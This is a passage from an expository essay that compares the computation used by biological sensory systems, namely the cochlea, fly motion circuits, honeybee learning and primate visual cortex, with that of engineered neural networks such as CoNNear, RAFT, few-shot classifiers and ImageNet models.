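CoNNear's published layer sizes imply about 1.5e11 FLOP/s, some 2,000 times the estimate for CARFAC and nearly 60,000 times what the spectrogram needs. As with the retina, a general-purpose network trained to imitate the tissue uses far more computation than a model designed from an understanding of how the tissue works. CoNNear also has hundreds of times as many parameters as the ear has synapses between inner hair cells and nerve fibres, because it has to represent the membrane's mechanics in its weights.

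Newer networks are smaller or cover more of the ear. *dCoNNear* (Wen, Torfs and Verhulst, 2025) uses 1.5 million parameters for the membrane, 0.3 million for the inner hair cells and 0.1 million for the nerve. It also removes false tones that the original CoNNear added to the sound when engineers used it to develop hearing aids. But it uses every weight for every sample, whereas CoNNear does much of its computation on a shortened version of the signal. dCoNNear's membrane network has an eighth as many parameters as CoNNear's but would need only 2.5 times less computation, about 6e10 FLOP/s at 20,000 samples per second.

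| Front end | Trained parameters | Approximate FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Log-mel spectrogram | none | 2.6e6 |
| CARFAC, 64 filters | none required | 7e7 |
| dCoNNear, membrane only | 1.5 million | 6e10 |
| CoNNear, membrane only | 11.7 million | 1.5e11 |

*An Efficient Neural Network for Modeling Human Auditory Neurograms for Speech* (Zohar, Nelken and Rafaely, 2025) presents a network that approximates a standard model of the auditory nerve. The original model needed 41 seconds to process 50 milliseconds of sound, while the network took about 22 milliseconds on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. The two outputs had a correlation of 0.93. The network was tested only on clean speech, at 33 frequencies, and left out the randomness of real spikes. Hearing-aid researchers sometimes leave out detail deliberately. *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning for Adjustable Joint Noise Reduction and Hearing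 Loss Compensation* (2026) keeps only the stages of the ear that matter most for its task, partly to reduce computation.

### Watts's model of the auditory pathway

The engineer Lloyd Watts tried to model much more of the auditory pathway than the cochlea. His company, Audience, built software models of parts of the pathway and checked them with the neuroscientists who had done the original research. By 2002 its demonstrations included a real-time cochlea model, a display of timing differences between the ears, and a program that detected several pitches at once.

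The futurist Ray Kurzweil used this work as evidence that engineers could reproduce the brain region by region. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he described a model of about fifteen auditory regions whose results on tests of hearing were very similar to those of human listeners. Kurzweil (2006) added that such tests do not prove the models perfect. Neither source gives scores, so it is hard to tell how close the match was.

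Watts's own reports are more useful for estimating computation. Watts (2012), in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, recalls that by 2003 a single-core 1.4 GHz computer could run models of the cochlea and auditory brainstem in real time at "near biological resolution", one process at a time. Such a computer performs at most a few billion operations per second, so each process needed no more than that. This limit is about what Moravec estimated for the retina. In a 2005 postscript to his paper on superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that replicating early hearing had given the same whole-brain figure as the retina, 1e14 operations per second. He cited no source and showed no calculation, so this is weak confirmation.

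The project also shows how the goal changes once engineers have to sell a product. *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (Watts, 2007) reports that the company spent two years on speech recognition in noise before turning to noise suppression for mobile phones. Its product did not use spikes, and it converted the cleaned-up signal back into sound, a step the brain does not need. The product was a functional replacement for part of the auditory system and used some of the same methods.

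Watts's model of the cochlea updated its output with every sample instead of every 10 milliseconds, so it could follow the individual pulses of the vocal cords. He used it instead of an ordinary spectrogram, which he thought was too coarse to separate a voice from a siren or from another voice.

### What the spectrogram loses

A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear at most about 0.7 milliseconds before the other. A spectrogram that produces one set of values every 10 milliseconds and discards phase cannot represent this delay. Spectrograms from two microphones would still show which side was louder, but they would lose the delay, which is the main cue people use to locate low-pitched sounds.

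Saddler and McDermott measured how much this kind of timing matters. They trained convolutional networks on simulated nerve spikes to do three tasks in background noise: locate a sound, recognise which of 433 people was speaking, and identify which of 794 words was in the middle of a two-second clip. They then trained new networks on spikes with blurred timing. Phase locking began to fade at about 3,000 Hz in the normal version, as it does in recordings from animals, and at 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz in the blurred versions. The blurring barely changed how strongly each part of the cochlea responded on average. For every task and level of blurring, they trained ten network designs and averaged the results.

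The most blurred version is a fair stand-in for the spectrogram, since 100 values per second can follow changes only up to 50 Hz. Going from 3,000 Hz to 50 Hz had very different effects on the three tasks:

- **Locating sounds:** the average error grew by 6.4 degrees.
- **Recognising voices:** accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points.
- **Recognising words:** accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points.

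In a further test with 43 kinds of background noise, precise timing improved voice recognition by an average of 14.9 points, and by as much as 29 for some noises, but improved word recognition by only 2.3. Almost all the benefit for voices came from timing between 50 and 320 Hz, the range that contains the pitch of most human speech.

So the spectrogram suits the task that made it popular. *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* provides some neural evidence for this. Networks trained to transcribe speech, including some that took log-mel features as input, predicted the firing of neurons in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys. For some neurons, they explained essentially all the variation that was not noise. But the study's finest time step was 20 milliseconds, so it provides little evidence about precise timing.

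People may use fine timing to recognize words, even though a machine can do nearly as well without it. In an earlier experiment, listeners found speech harder to understand in noise when researchers removed its rapid oscillations and kept only its slower changes in loudness. Saddler and McDermott's networks with precise timing had the same difficulty, but the 50 Hz networks did not.

The ear's timing is also finer than some tasks require. Networks with timing up to 3,000 Hz could detect timing differences of about 20 microseconds between the ears for tones as high as 2,500 Hz, where people cannot use such differences. Yet these networks located natural sounds no better than the 1,000 Hz networks did. The finer timing may still be useful for other tasks, since other research suggests that human pitch perception depends on timing above 1,000 Hz. The experiment was also limited to stationary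 sound sources and a small vocabulary, and people still located sounds better than any of the networks in the loudest noise.

Saddler and McDermott also repeated their experiments with a much simpler model of the cochlea, made of fixed filters, rectification, smoothing and a curve for each type of nerve fibre. It lacked the real ear's changing amplification, but the results were mostly the same. For these tasks, precise timing mattered more than copying the cochlea's mechanics faithfully.

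Engineers can recover some of the lost timing without simulating a cochlea. A program can slide the raw signal from one microphone past the signal from another and find the delay at which they match best. At 16,000 samples per second, a range of 0.7 milliseconds in either direction contains 23 possible delays. Testing all of them takes about 740,000 FLOP/s, less than a third of what one spectrogram requires. This works well for one sound in a quiet room. Echoes and competing sounds produce false matches, and distinguishing them from the real one takes more computation.

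## Insect vision

The estimates for the retina and the cochlea depend on guesses about how many synapses the tissue has and what each one does. Estimates for insects require less guesswork. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) reports that a honeybee's brain has about a million neurons and is smaller than a cubic millimetre. For the fruit fly, researchers also have connectomes, maps that show which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern, Lösche and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the cells that a fly sees with. An engineer can therefore build a network with a fly's wiring and count its operations.

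### The correlation detector

A photoreceptor in a fly's eye responds in the same way whether an object passes it from the left or from the right. To find the direction, the fly has to compare neighbouring points over time. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, trace the classic account of this comparison to Hassenstein and Reichardt, who based it on the way beetles turned as they walked on a spherical maze. Their correlation detector takes the brightness at two neighbouring points, A and B, and works as follows:

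1. It delays the signal from A and multiplies it by the current signal from B.
2. It delays the signal from B and multiplies it by the current signal from A.
3. It subtracts the second product from the first.

R(t) = A(t − d) × B(t) − B(t − d) × A(t)

Suppose the delay d is 20 milliseconds and a spot of light takes 20 milliseconds to move from A to B. The delayed signal from A then coincides with the current signal from B, so the first product is large, the second is zero, and R is positive. A spot moving the other way makes R negative. If the detector added the signals instead of multiplying them, its average output would be the same for both directions.

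Each detector needs about ten operations per time step, a tenth of what Moravec allowed for one detection in the retina. Updating a horizontal and a vertical detector 50 times per second at each of 721 points, roughly the number of facets in a fruit fly's eye, would take about 7e5 FLOP/s.

An engineer would find the detector's output awkward to use, because a faint, fast pattern can produce the same output as a bold, slow one. Doubling a pattern's contrast doubles both signals and so quadruples their product. The fly seems to have this problem too. Borst and colleagues report that large motion-sensitive cells deep in its visual system respond to contrast as the detector does.

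T4 and T5 cells carry out the comparison. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes, one each for upward, downward, forward and backward motion. When experimenters blocked both types, flies stopped turning to follow a moving scene and lost their landing and avoidance responses. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (2022) describes how a single T4 cell multiplies some of its inputs and divides by others.

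### A network with the fly's wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tested how much of this follows from the wiring alone. They combined microscope reconstructions of small regions into one local circuit of 64 cell types and repeated it across 721 columns, each corresponding to one facet of the eye. The resulting network has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

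The strength of each connection is the product of three numbers:

strength = number of synapses × sign × scale

The number of synapses came from the microscope images. The sign, which makes a connection excitatory or inhibitory, came mostly from data on the chemicals each cell type releases. Only the scale was left to training. All connections between the same two cell types shared one scale, which gave 604 scales. Each cell type also had a resting voltage and a time constant, which sets how quickly its voltage changes. These added 130 values, with one cell type counted twice because its two ends behave separately, for a total of 734 free parameters.

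The team trained the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of apparent movement at each point in an image. They used 23 sequences from the animated film *Sintel*, reducing each frame to 721 greyscale points and feeding the sequences in at 50 steps per second. A small convolutional decoder turned the activity of 34 cell types into flow estimates. The decoder received only the activity at the current moment, so it depended on the fly circuit to detect motion.

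The networks' predictions matched recordings from 26 earlier studies quite well, although no recordings from real flies were used in training. Across 50 trained versions, the median prediction was right for all 32 cell types already known to prefer either brightening or darkening. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells are direction-selective and that the cells feeding them are not. When the team left the free parameters at random values, the networks still predicted the preference for brightening or darkening but predicted direction selectivity poorly.

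The match is weaker for individual networks. Some versions had T4 cells that preferred downward motion when the real cells prefer upward motion, yet their average error on the flow task was 5.316, compared with 5.297 for the correct versions. A network can therefore perform the task almost equally well with the wrong mechanism. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that no single trained version has the correct preferred direction for all eight T4 and T5 subtypes.

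The model's synapses also cannot multiply. Borst and colleagues describe T4 and T5 cells as boosting their response to motion in the preferred direction and suppressing their response to motion in the opposite direction, while the model only suppresses. Lappalainen and colleagues cite voltage recordings that match the model on this point, so the simplification may not be a mistake.

The 734 parameters make the circuit look simpler than it is, because the wiring holds much of the information. If the team had known which cell types connect but not the synapse counts, they would have had to fit 55,185 parameters. The network needs 3,693 numbers, counting the 604 signs and 2,355 distinct synapse counts taken from the fly. That is still only one number for every 400 connections, because the same circuit repeats across the eye.

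### Optical-flow networks in engineering

Updating 1.5 million connections 50 times a second takes about 1.5e8 FLOP/s, at one multiplication and one addition per connection. The decoder takes more computation than the fly circuit it reads. Its layer sizes imply about 7,400 parameters, and applying them at every point takes another 5e8 FLOP/s.

Engineers call the same task optical flow and usually solve it with much larger networks. *ProbDiffFlow* (2025) reports that two standard designs, PWC-Net and RAFT, need 180 billion and 805 billion FLOP respectively for one pair of *Sintel* frames. These networks estimate motion at each frame's 446,464 pixels, so the fairest comparison is computation per point. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained an ordinary convolutional network with 414,666 parameters, using the fly's own 721 points, to estimate how low the error could go.

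| System | Points per frame | FLOP per point per frame | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation detectors | 721 | 20 | 7e5 |
| Fly network without decoder | 721 | 4,200 | 1.5e8 |
| Fly network with decoder | 721 | 19,000 | 7e8 |
| Ordinary network on the fly's task | 721 | 830,000 | 1.4e10 |
| PWC-Net | 446,464 | 400,000 | 4e12 |
| RAFT | 446,464 | 1,800,000 | 2e13 |

The fly networks and the detectors run at 50 steps per second here, and the others run at the film's 24 frames per second. RAFT uses nearly a hundred times as much computation per point and frame as the fly network with its decoder. Resolution doesn't explain the whole gap, because the ordinary network uses 40 times as much on the same input.

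Some of the extra computation improves accuracy. *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (2026) gives RAFT's published average error on the easier version of *Sintel* as 1.43 pixels. The fly networks' error was about 5.3, but the figures are not directly comparable because the fly networks saw a coarse grey image and had trained on other clips from the same film. A fly may not need RAFT's precision. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* notes that many insects fly acrobatically despite their eyes' low resolution.

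Engineers who build small robots use smaller networks. *TinyFlow* (Song and Singh, 2026) presents one with 1.26 million parameters for drones and similar machines, and compares it with NanoFlowNet, which has about 170,000 and runs on a palm-sized quadcopter. *TinyFlow*'s error on the film *Sintel* is 6.29 pixels, though it was not trained on the film.

*NSFlow* (2026) describes a much smaller method, with about 1,000 parameters, for tracking a camera's own movement. It needs 0.27 billion FLOP per image, or about 3,500 per pixel at 320 × 240, slightly less than the fly circuit uses per point without its decoder. Tracking a camera's movement is easier than estimating the motion of everything in view, but tracking its own movement is one of the main things a fly uses optic flow for.

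Two other papers may help separate the value of the fly's wiring from the value of a small network. *FlyHack* (2026) compares the fly network with ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same task. The smallest of these has 8,161 parameters, the same number as the fly network and its decoder together, so a conventional design can be just as small. It needs about 16,000 FLOP per point if it uses each parameter once per point. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wiring, because the networks also differ in how they handle time. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes a model with no added decoder. The model follows the fly's wiring from the eye to the mushroom body, the insect's learning centre, and training can only weaken or rescale existing connections.

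### Honeybees and few-shot classifiers

Motion detection is mostly built in from birth. Bees also learn to recognise new things, a more demanding task on which they can be compared with machines. In 2021 Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern who posted as guicost on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, compared bees with a few-shot image classifier. This kind of network learns a new category from one or a few examples.

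The bee data came from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four pictures on a far wall, one of which led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes. After three days and about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees had learned to pick the picture identical to the sample. The experimenters then tested them with new pictures, where the right choice was in the same category as the sample but not identical to it. The bees chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They did no better with identical pictures, and Shor suspected that poor eyesight limited them, since each picture would have looked to the bee like an image of about 20 × 20 pixels.

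Shor compared the bees with a 2019 network by Lee and colleagues that sorts 32 × 32 images into five categories after seeing one example of each. The network scored 72.8 percent. The bees scored 60 percent with four choices, which Shor estimates would be about 55 percent with five. The network was therefore somewhat more accurate, though its categories were probably easier to tell apart.

The estimate of the bee's computation applies Carlsmith's method, with middle values from his ranges, to a million neurons and a billion synapses:

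- **Synapses:** 1e9 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3e9 FLOP/s
- **Firing decisions:** 1e6 neurons × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e10 FLOP/s
- **Share used for the task:** one third, for the mushroom bodies, or about 4e9 FLOP/s
- **Time per choice:** 5 seconds, which gives 2e10 FLOP

Shor put the classifier at 2e7 FLOP per image, so the bee appeared to use 1,000 times as much computation as the machine.

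This ratio is sensitive to uncertain estimates. Shor admitted that the five seconds was a somewhat arbitrary guess. Most of the bee's total comes from firing decisions, and using the low end of Carlsmith's range for those would cut the ratio to about 250.

The figure for the classifier is probably a bigger problem. Shor estimated it by scaling the figure for a different network, ResNet-18, by depth and image size, and noted that working from the network's own description would be more accurate. Lee and colleagues' network has wider layers than ResNet-18, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 channels in its four blocks, and it does not shrink the image before the first block. Its convolutions add up to about 1e9 FLOP per image, 50 times Shor's figure. That alone would reduce the ratio from 1,000 to 20. The estimate for the machine also covers only one picture, while the bee had to look at five on each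 visit.

Readers also objected that the post compares a specialised network with an animal that does much else. Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, and that they can probably classify a wider range of images than the network. A bee might also know the right answer but fly somewhere else. Shah guessed that such considerations should change the result by a factor of about 50, from 1,000 to 20. He offered this figure as an adjustment to forecasts about more general AI systems, not as a measurement of bees.

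Giurfa's review describes much else that bees can do. They learn rules such as "same", "different", "above" and "below", transfer what they have learned from one sense to another, and do some rudimentary arithmetic. Shor had allowed for these other abilities only by counting a third of the brain, and another commenter thought the part doing this task was probably much smaller.

Other comments would shift the comparison in opposite directions. One reader noted that it left out the computation used to train the network. Another said that engineers could cut the computation needed to run the classifier by at least a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. Shah's correction and the recount of the classifier address separate errors, so both could apply. Together they would bring the ratio to about 0.4, with the bee slightly ahead.

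### Scanning as a substitute for neurons

Bees fly close to a pattern and scan it rather than taking it in at a single glance. MaBouDi, Richter and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour in bumblebees in *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task*. A related team led from the University of Sheffield then built a model to find out what the scanning contributes.

In *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025), a simulated bee moves past a pattern and takes five overlapping views of 75 × 75 pixels. The signals pass from 5,625 photoreceptors through layers of 625 and 250 neurons to 50 neurons in the lobula, the third stage of the bee's visual system. Each lobula neuron receives the five views through different delays, so that they arrive at the same moment. This extends the principle of the correlation detector from two points to five views.

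The model first adjusted its connections by viewing 50,000 short sequences from pictures of flowers and landscapes, without any rewards. Its lobula neurons came to respond to edges at particular angles moving in particular directions. A simulated mushroom body then learned from rewards and punishments to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. How well it did depended heavily on the way it moved:

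| Scanning | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Lower left corner, normal speed | at least 98% |
| Lower half, normal speed | at least 96% |
| Fast scan | 70% |
| Whole pattern, normal speed | 60–63% |
| No movement | 60% |

Real bees also tend to scan the lower part of these patterns. With 36 lobula neurons instead of 50, the model could still tell two human faces apart more often than chance. With 16, it could tell simpler patterns apart but not faces.

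The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* quotes one of the researchers calling such numbers "staggeringly small". They are, but 36 is only the width of the narrowest stage, and the system also needs thousands of receptors and hundreds of neurons before it. The connections into the 250-neuron layer alone have about 156,000 weights. Using each weight once per scan takes about 3e5 FLOP, excluding the simulation of individual spikes, so the whole model still needs very little computation compared with an image classifier.

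It also failed when MaBouDi and colleagues tested it on patterns that differ only in how bars are arranged across four quadrants, which real bees can learn. They think it would need longer and more flexible scans, with some memory to connect them. Movement reduces the number of neurons needed partly by taking more time, and a robot with a sharper camera might get the same information from one frame.

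### Which side is leaner

The fly's motion circuit uses 20 to 100 times less computation per point than the networks engineers normally build. Correlation detectors need only about 1/200 as much as the fly circuit, but their output mixes speed with contrast, and they don't do whatever else the circuit's 64 cell types do. On this evidence, the fly's motion circuit doesn't look wasteful.

By parameter count, the engineered systems are simpler, though not always by much. TinyFlow has nearly as many parameters as the fly network has connections, and NanoFlowNet has about a ninth as many. Only NSFlow, which does a narrower job, has three orders of magnitude fewer. Most of the classifier's apparent thousandfold advantage in computation over the bee disappears when its layers are counted properly, and the remaining difference is smaller than the uncertainty about the bee's computation.

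## Recognising objects in photographs

The honeybees in the maze sorted pictures into four kinds. People can name thousands of kinds of object, usually at a glance, using a chain of cortical areas that contains several hundred million neurons. The computation that machines need to label a photograph varies by a factor of more than ten thousand, so any comparison with the brain depends heavily on the choice of machine.

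### From V1 to the inferior temporal cortex

The optic nerve carries the retina's signals to the thalamus, a relay near the middle of the brain, which passes them to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. From there, they travel forward through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain near the ears.

Many neurons in V1 respond to an edge at one angle in one small part of the scene. Others respond to the same edge anywhere within a slightly larger region. In later areas, neurons respond to larger parts of the scene and to more complicated features. Some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex respond to faces, or to objects of a certain shape, almost regardless of size and position. The first signals arrive there about a tenth of a second after a picture appears, so neurons at each stage have time to fire only a few spikes. Many connections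 also run from later areas back to earlier ones.

Human V1 has about 280 million neurons. Bostrom's figure of 5,000 synapses per neuron gives it 1.4e12 synapses, while Carlsmith's totals for the whole brain imply between 3e11 and 3e12. For macaques, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust gave counts in 2012 of about 190 million neurons in V1, 150 million in V2, 68 million in V4 and 69 million in the inferior temporal cortex. If human brains have the same proportions, the whole route from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex contains about 700 million neurons and 3.5e12 synapses, two and a half times as many as V1.

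### How a network labels a picture

A convolutional network works a little like this route. Many filters in its first layers come to detect edges. Later layers combine the results, and the network merges neighbouring positions, so each later filter covers more of the picture. ResNet-50, a widely used design from 2015, reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 features at each point. It averages each feature over the grid, multiplies the 2,048 averages by a table of weights to get one score for each of 1,000 categories, and outputs the category with the highest score.

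A vision transformer starts differently. It cuts the image into squares, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers that also records its position. It adds one more list to represent the whole image. The network then passes all the lists through a series of identical blocks. Each block does two things:

1. It compares every list with every other list, and adds to each one a mixture of the others, weighted by how well they match.
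2. It runs each list separately through a small network, using the same weights for all of them.

After the last block, a final table of weights turns the list for the whole image into scores.

A transformer's cost is easy to estimate, because it uses nearly every parameter once per square, for one multiplication and one addition:

FLOP per image ≈ 2 × parameters × squares

The standard ViT-B model has 86 million parameters, and a 256 × 256 image contains 256 squares, so the formula gives 4.4e10 FLOP. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (Zhu, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.7e10. Most of the difference comes from comparing the squares' lists of numbers with each other, which the formula leaves out.

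### Sizes and costs since 2012

Most of these networks are compared on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which the network's first choice matches the label. Its operation counts treat a multiplication and an addition as two operations, although many published figures count the pair as one.

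| Network | Year | Parameters | FLOP per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 1.4e9 | 63% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 26 million | 8e9 | 76% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 3.5 million | 6e8 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | 22 billion | 1.1e13 | 89.5% |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | 7 billion | 1.4e13 | 88.4% |
| EUPE-ViT-B | 2026 | 86 million | 3.5e10 | 84.1% |

AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Three years later, ResNet-50 was considerably more accurate with fewer than half as many parameters, though it needed about six times as much computation. MobileNetV2, designed for phones, is more accurate than AlexNet with less than half the computation. ViT-22B, one of the largest networks, uses about 8,000 times as much computation per image as AlexNet and has between a third and a quarter of its error rate.

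Meta's DINOv3 learned its features without labels. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (*DINOv3*, 2025) then froze the network and trained only a final layer on ImageNet's categories. DINOv3 has a third as many parameters as ViT-22B but used slightly more computation per image in this test, because it processed 512 × 512 images, each split into 1,024 squares.

Zhu and colleagues built EUPE-ViT-B, a small network, to run on phones and still be useful for many visual tasks. They first trained a network with 1.9 billion parameters to combine the abilities of three other large networks, then trained the small one to reproduce that network's output. In a simple test that gives each image the most common label among the ten most similar training images, the 1.9-billion-parameter network scored 87.0 percent and the small one, with a twentieth as many parameters, scored 84.1 percent. An iPhone 15 Pro can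 run the small network on a 256 × 256 image in 55 milliseconds without using its graphics processor. Moravec predicted this separation of training from use.

Shrinking the network further soon lowers accuracy. The version with 21 million parameters scored 78.2 percent, and the one with 6 million scored 66.3 percent.

### The 5 percent human error rate

The often-cited human error rate of about 5 percent on ImageNet comes from one person. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, asked two annotators to choose five labels for each image, and counted an answer as correct if the official label was among the five. The first annotator practised on 500 images, then got 5.1 percent of another 1,500 wrong. GoogLeNet, the winner of that year's contest, got 6.8 percent of the same 1,500 wrong. The second annotator practised on only 100 images and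 got 12.0 percent of 258 wrong.

Much of the difficulty lay in the list of categories. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and 37 percent of the first annotator's errors came from confusing similar animals or other closely related categories. In another 24 percent, the annotator had not thought of the right category. The 5 percent figure therefore reflects memory of the 1,000 category names as much as vision. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and the annotator made no errors of that kind.

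In early 2015, He and colleagues claimed that their system had passed human accuracy on ImageNet. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested that claim much more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Five of the researchers were the human participants. They trained on ImageNet images for about two months and wrote a guide to the hard categories. They then labelled 2,000 new images, taking a median of 26 seconds per image, and could consult the guide and 100 example pictures for each category.

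The team also changed the scoring. Official labels name one object per picture, but a photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard, a mouse and a mug. The participants and their colleagues reviewed the networks' answers and accepted any correct label. Half of the 2,000 images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure.

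| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Objects only, ImageNet | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

The best network fell within the human range on the original images, but even the least accurate person beat it on the 590 categories of inanimate objects. People did about equally well on the original and newer images, while all 72 networks did worse on the newer ones. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All the networks got the same 27 wrong, including 19 of objects such as a cup or a nail. The human sample is very small, and its members knew ImageNet far better than most people do.

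Networks have since improved. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that the best ones exceeded 97 percent under this more lenient scoring, about the same as the most accurate person. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes were acceptable answers, but human reviewers found about 40 percent obviously wrong.

ImageNet's labels now limit what it can measure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images had more than one correct label. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had earlier found more than one correct label for only 15 percent of images, but their raters did not check images on which all the networks agreed with the original label.

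Some networks have learned ImageNet's labelling errors. Volkov and colleagues left out pictures that show none of the 1,000 categories. On the remaining pictures, EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 91.3 percent with the old labels and 91.4 percent with the new ones. The old label was wrong for 4,150 of these pictures, and EVA-02 could have reached its score with the old labels only by repeating the wrong label for at least a third of them. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4, which depends less on ImageNet's labels, gained 5 points when the labels were corrected, though it still scored only 78 percent. A difference of a point or two between a person and a network on the old labels therefore means little.

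### V1 against a large network and a small one

In *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, Gunnar Zarncke compared V1 with CoAtNet-7, a network that combines convolution with a transformer. CoAtNet-7 has 2.5e9 parameters and needs 2.6e12 FLOP per image. Zarncke assumed that it processes ten images per second.

V1's synapses outnumber the network's parameters by 1.4e12 to 2.5e9, a factor of about 560. Weight sharing would lead one to expect a gap of roughly this size. For computation, Carlsmith's range of firing rates gives:

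- **V1:** 1.4e12 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 1.4e11 to 1.4e12 synaptic events per second
- **CoAtNet-7:** 2.6e12 FLOP × 10 images per second = 2.6e13 FLOP/s

The network performs about 20 to 200 operations for every synaptic event in V1. V1 uses far less computation than the network if each event counts as one FLOP, but at 100 FLOP per event, the top of Carlsmith's range, V1's total can reach 1.4e14 FLOP/s, more than the network uses.

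The result reverses for a smaller network, EfficientNet-B2 (2019), which has about 9 million parameters and needs about 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. V1 has 14 to 140 times as many synaptic events per second, so the network uses less computation even if each event counts as only one FLOP. The larger network uses 2,600 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, and its top-1 accuracy is about 11 points higher, at 91 percent compared with 80.

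| System | Synapses or parameters | Synaptic events or FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.4e12 | 1.4e11 to 1.4e12 |
| CoAtNet-7 | 2.5e9 | 2.6e13 |
| EUPE-ViT-B | 8.6e7 | 3.5e11 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 9e6 | 1e10 |

The fairest comparison uses the smallest network that labels pictures as well as people do. EfficientNet-B2 probably doesn't qualify. In the test by Shankar and colleagues, networks scored a median of 8.9 points higher under the lenient scoring than under top-1. Adding that to EfficientNet-B2's top-1 score would put it at about 89 percent, below all five people. The same adjustment puts EUPE-ViT-B at about 93 percent, just inside the human range, although nobody has tested it this way and it might well do worse on objects. Its computation falls within V1's range of synaptic events. On this rough comparison, the engineered system has more than ten thousand times fewer parameters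 than its biological counterpart but may need just as much computation.

Zarncke doubted that the comparison was valid at all, and considered not publishing it. V1 and its neighbours do much more than label still pictures:

- They work with a more detailed image. The eye has 120 million rods, whereas the network receives about a quarter of a million pixels.
- They help build a stable scene from the blurred fragments that the eye collects as it jumps around.
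- They may contribute to something like a three-dimensional model of the surroundings.
- They follow movement and change, including what people in the scene are doing.

The first point is weaker than it looks, because the cortex and the network receive inputs of similar size. About a million fibres leave each eye, and a 512 × 512 colour image contains about 790,000 numbers. The other three are serious, because they mean that a network can match people at labelling without matching V1, and that V1's operations support abilities the network lacks.

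Another mismatch is less favourable to the brain, because V1 doesn't recognise objects by itself. Zarncke left out the later areas to keep the estimate conservative and to avoid counting abilities that networks lack. Including the whole route to the inferior temporal cortex would multiply the biological figures by about 2.5. Even then, CoAtNet-7 would use more operations than the brain has synaptic events, and EfficientNet-B2 would use fewer.

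### Distorted images and misleading textures

Two systems can agree on ordinary photographs and still recognise objects in different ways. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape about 96 percent of the time, and those of the neural network ResNet-50 did so 22 percent of the time. The team then trained the same network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Its share of shape answers rose to 81 percent, and it recognised objects more accurately under many kinds of distortion. The number of parameters had not changed, so the network's earlier reliance on texture came mostly from its training data.

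In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and a partly different team compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including silhouettes, sketches, and photographs with added noise or low contrast. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second. On most of the sets, the best networks were now more accurate than the people. But the networks still failed on different images from the people, and networks of quite different designs tended to fail on the same images as one another. When networks had training sets 10 to 1,000 times larger, their errors often matched people's more closely.

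Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that ViT-22B chose shape in 87 percent of the conflicting pictures, the closest any model had come to human results. It had trained on about 4 billion labelled images.

More parameters do not guarantee this kind of robustness. Siméoni and colleagues tested several large networks on ObjectNet, whose photographs show household objects from odd angles and in unexpected places:

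| Network | Parameters | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 18 billion | 71.9% |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 69.7% |
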